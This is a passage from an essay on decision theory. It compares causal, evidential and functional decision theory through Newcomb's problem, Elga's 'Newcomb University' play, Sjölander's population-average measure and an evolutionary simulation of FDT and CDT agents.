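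Schwarz would compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face each one. On that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He concedes that FDT agents would often do better on average across a population, and that he can't prove his test is the right one. An engineer building a traveller should use the population average, which covers everyone in the desert. But the traveller in town already knows she was rescued, so a defender of the second premise needs to argue that she should still choose as the engineer would.

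### What would have happened otherwise

A causal theorist might say that she doesn't need to count anybody, because taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether box B is full or empty. But the student who wanted to skip studying could argue in the same way, since having fun was better for her whether she passed or failed. Dominance settles a choice only if the states don't depend on the acts. Suppose we divide Newcomb's problem by whether the predictor is right:

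| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates if we divide the states by whether the prediction is right. A causal theorist rejects this division because, with the prediction already fixed, the agent's act affects whether it is right. One-boxers reject the division by whether box B is full or empty, because they think its contents depend on the choice in the way that matters. For an evidentialist that dependence is evidential, and for a defender of FDT it is subjunctive. We therefore have to decide which kind of dependence counts before we can apply dominance.

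As with the termite letter, Yudkowsky and Soares object that when a CDT agent says what would have happened if she had taken one box, she describes a perfect predictor making a mistake. An FDT agent would say that the box would then have held a million. A causal theorist finds this just as strange, since nothing the agent did could have put the money there. Each agent can claim to have done as well as possible, given her own account of what was possible.

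Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that any sensible theory is best by its own standard, so the strongest argument against it is a case that makes its standard look foolish. Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, does this to both CDT and EDT, in the form of a short play. Professor Causey follows CDT and keeps sticking his finger into special electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and runs one of two programs:

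| | It predicted a touch | It predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch the outlet | Shock | A pleasant melody |
| Don't touch it | A worse shock | Nothing |

Touching is better under either program, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock each time. The first-year students, who haven't taken his course, walk by unharmed.

Professor Evidentia follows EDT and wants to spare her visitor pain. Last week, a device predicted whether she would give the visitor an electric shock today. It immediately gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't, and did nothing otherwise. Evidentia therefore prepares to shock the visitor, since one shock in total is better than twenty. The visitor remembers what happened last week and begs her not to. Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears, because if she learned whether the device had shocked the visitor, she would see no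 point in giving the shock, whichever way it had gone.

An FDT agent would leave the outlets alone and shock the visitor, provided both predictions depended on her decision procedure. She wouldn't need to block her ears, because she would still administer the shock if the visitor told her that there had been no shocks last week. A policy of holding back after hearing this would probably have led to twenty shocks. She is the only one of the three professors who would hurt somebody while knowing that it could no longer do any good.

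Elga points out that the two situations have the same structure, so any theory that approves of one professor's choice must reject the other's. He thinks intuitions about them respond to inessential details. Readers may suspect, for example, that the outlets are ordinary and that the prediction device is a smoke detector. If he is right, a defender of either theory has to explain away the intuitions against it as well as argue for it. A defender of FDT has to do the same with the intuition against it in Bomb.

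### A population that follows one theory

Two attempts to compare decision theories use an explicit measure of success. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give the highest average utility. He writes the average under theory d as E(U(d)). It differs from the average utility of people who already follow d, who may have a lesion or some other trait that affects how well they do.

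Sjölander assumes that people's beliefs are correct where their theory relies on them, and that following a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. He proves that CDT then does at least as well as any theory, such as EDT, that has everyone perform the same act. His own "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximizes the utility she expects for herself instead of the population's average, does better still. If smoking suits some people and harms others, this theory lets each person choose accordingly.

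The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor responds to people's decision theories. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast rises when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT has the higher average only if

```
Δ  <  $1,000 / $1,000,000  =  0.001
```

If the predictor bases her forecasts on age, sex and education, changing people's decision theory wouldn't change those forecasts, so Δ is zero and CDT's followers are $1,000 better off. If she remains 99% accurate whichever theory people follow, Δ is 0.98 and one-boxers are $979,000 better off. This result applies to every theory that always recommends taking one box, including FDT.

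Sjölander doesn't analyse the hitchhiker or the letter, but his measure extends easily to them. Changing everyone's theory can't change how many houses have termites, so refusing the letter's demand for money has the better average. Getting everyone to pay the driver is worthwhile if it raises their chance of rescue by more than about a thousandth of the new chance. With suitable predictors, the measure therefore favours one-boxing, smoking, paying the driver and refusing the letter's demand, which are FDT's recommendations.

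This is the clearest support for the first premise, and it doesn't depend on a contested idea of fairness. But it doesn't affect the second premise. A causal theorist can agree that a policy-maker should teach people to take one box before the predictor studies them, because the teaching would help cause the predictor to put the million in the box. She already says the same about binding precommitments.

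### A simulation of natural selection

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates FDT and CDT agents competing for survival. After each generation of games, the program copies 1% of the agents and removes 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. It also changes the type of 0.1% at random. The simulation leaves out EDT because of its "problems and unpopularity".

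In the first game, pairs of agents play a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and simple cooperators. CDT agents always defect. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type with 90% accuracy, and FDT agents cooperate only when it indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents have an expected payoff of 6.8 per game, against 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators, and they come to dominate. In runs with weaker signals, FDT agents dominate only if accuracy is at least about 65%. At 60% or below, they always defect, as CDT agents do.

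The FDT agents won partly by favoring other FDT agents. Because the signal reveals a player's type and not her planned act, they defect against simple cooperators, who would have cooperated with them. By Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, a game is unfair if other players treat you according to your decision theory.

In another game, players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, the CDT agents guess 23.68 and the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. But the program makes CDT agents ignore one another when they estimate the average, a simplification that the paper itself calls shallow. CDT doesn't require this, because a CDT agent can forecast the other players' guesses even though she can't influence them. If both types forecast everyone correctly,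 they would all guess 20 and FDT would have no advantage.

The simulation of Newcomb's problem with see-through boxes is a better test, and the paper treats it as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. The boxes hold $1,000 and $10,000, and the predictor is 99% accurate about what each agent would do on seeing both boxes full. An FDT agent averages $9,910 per round and a CDT agent averages $1,100. Starting from equal numbers in a population of 3,000, FDT agents took over within 100 generations. When the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy varied at random, FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, at accuracies as low as about 69%.

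The program adds up what each agent earns over all its rounds, including those in which the agent finds the second box empty, so its results average over everyone the predictor has judged. An agent who takes both boxes does better whenever both are full, but she rarely finds them that way, which lowers her total. The paper aims to settle the question empirically with such a result. But a causal theorist could have predicted the result from the payoffs, and she disputes only whether it bears on what to do in front of a full box.

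Selection also acts on what agents do, whatever their reasons. In the hitchhiker version of the game, a CDT agent who cares enough about keeping her word would leave as many descendants as an FDT agent.
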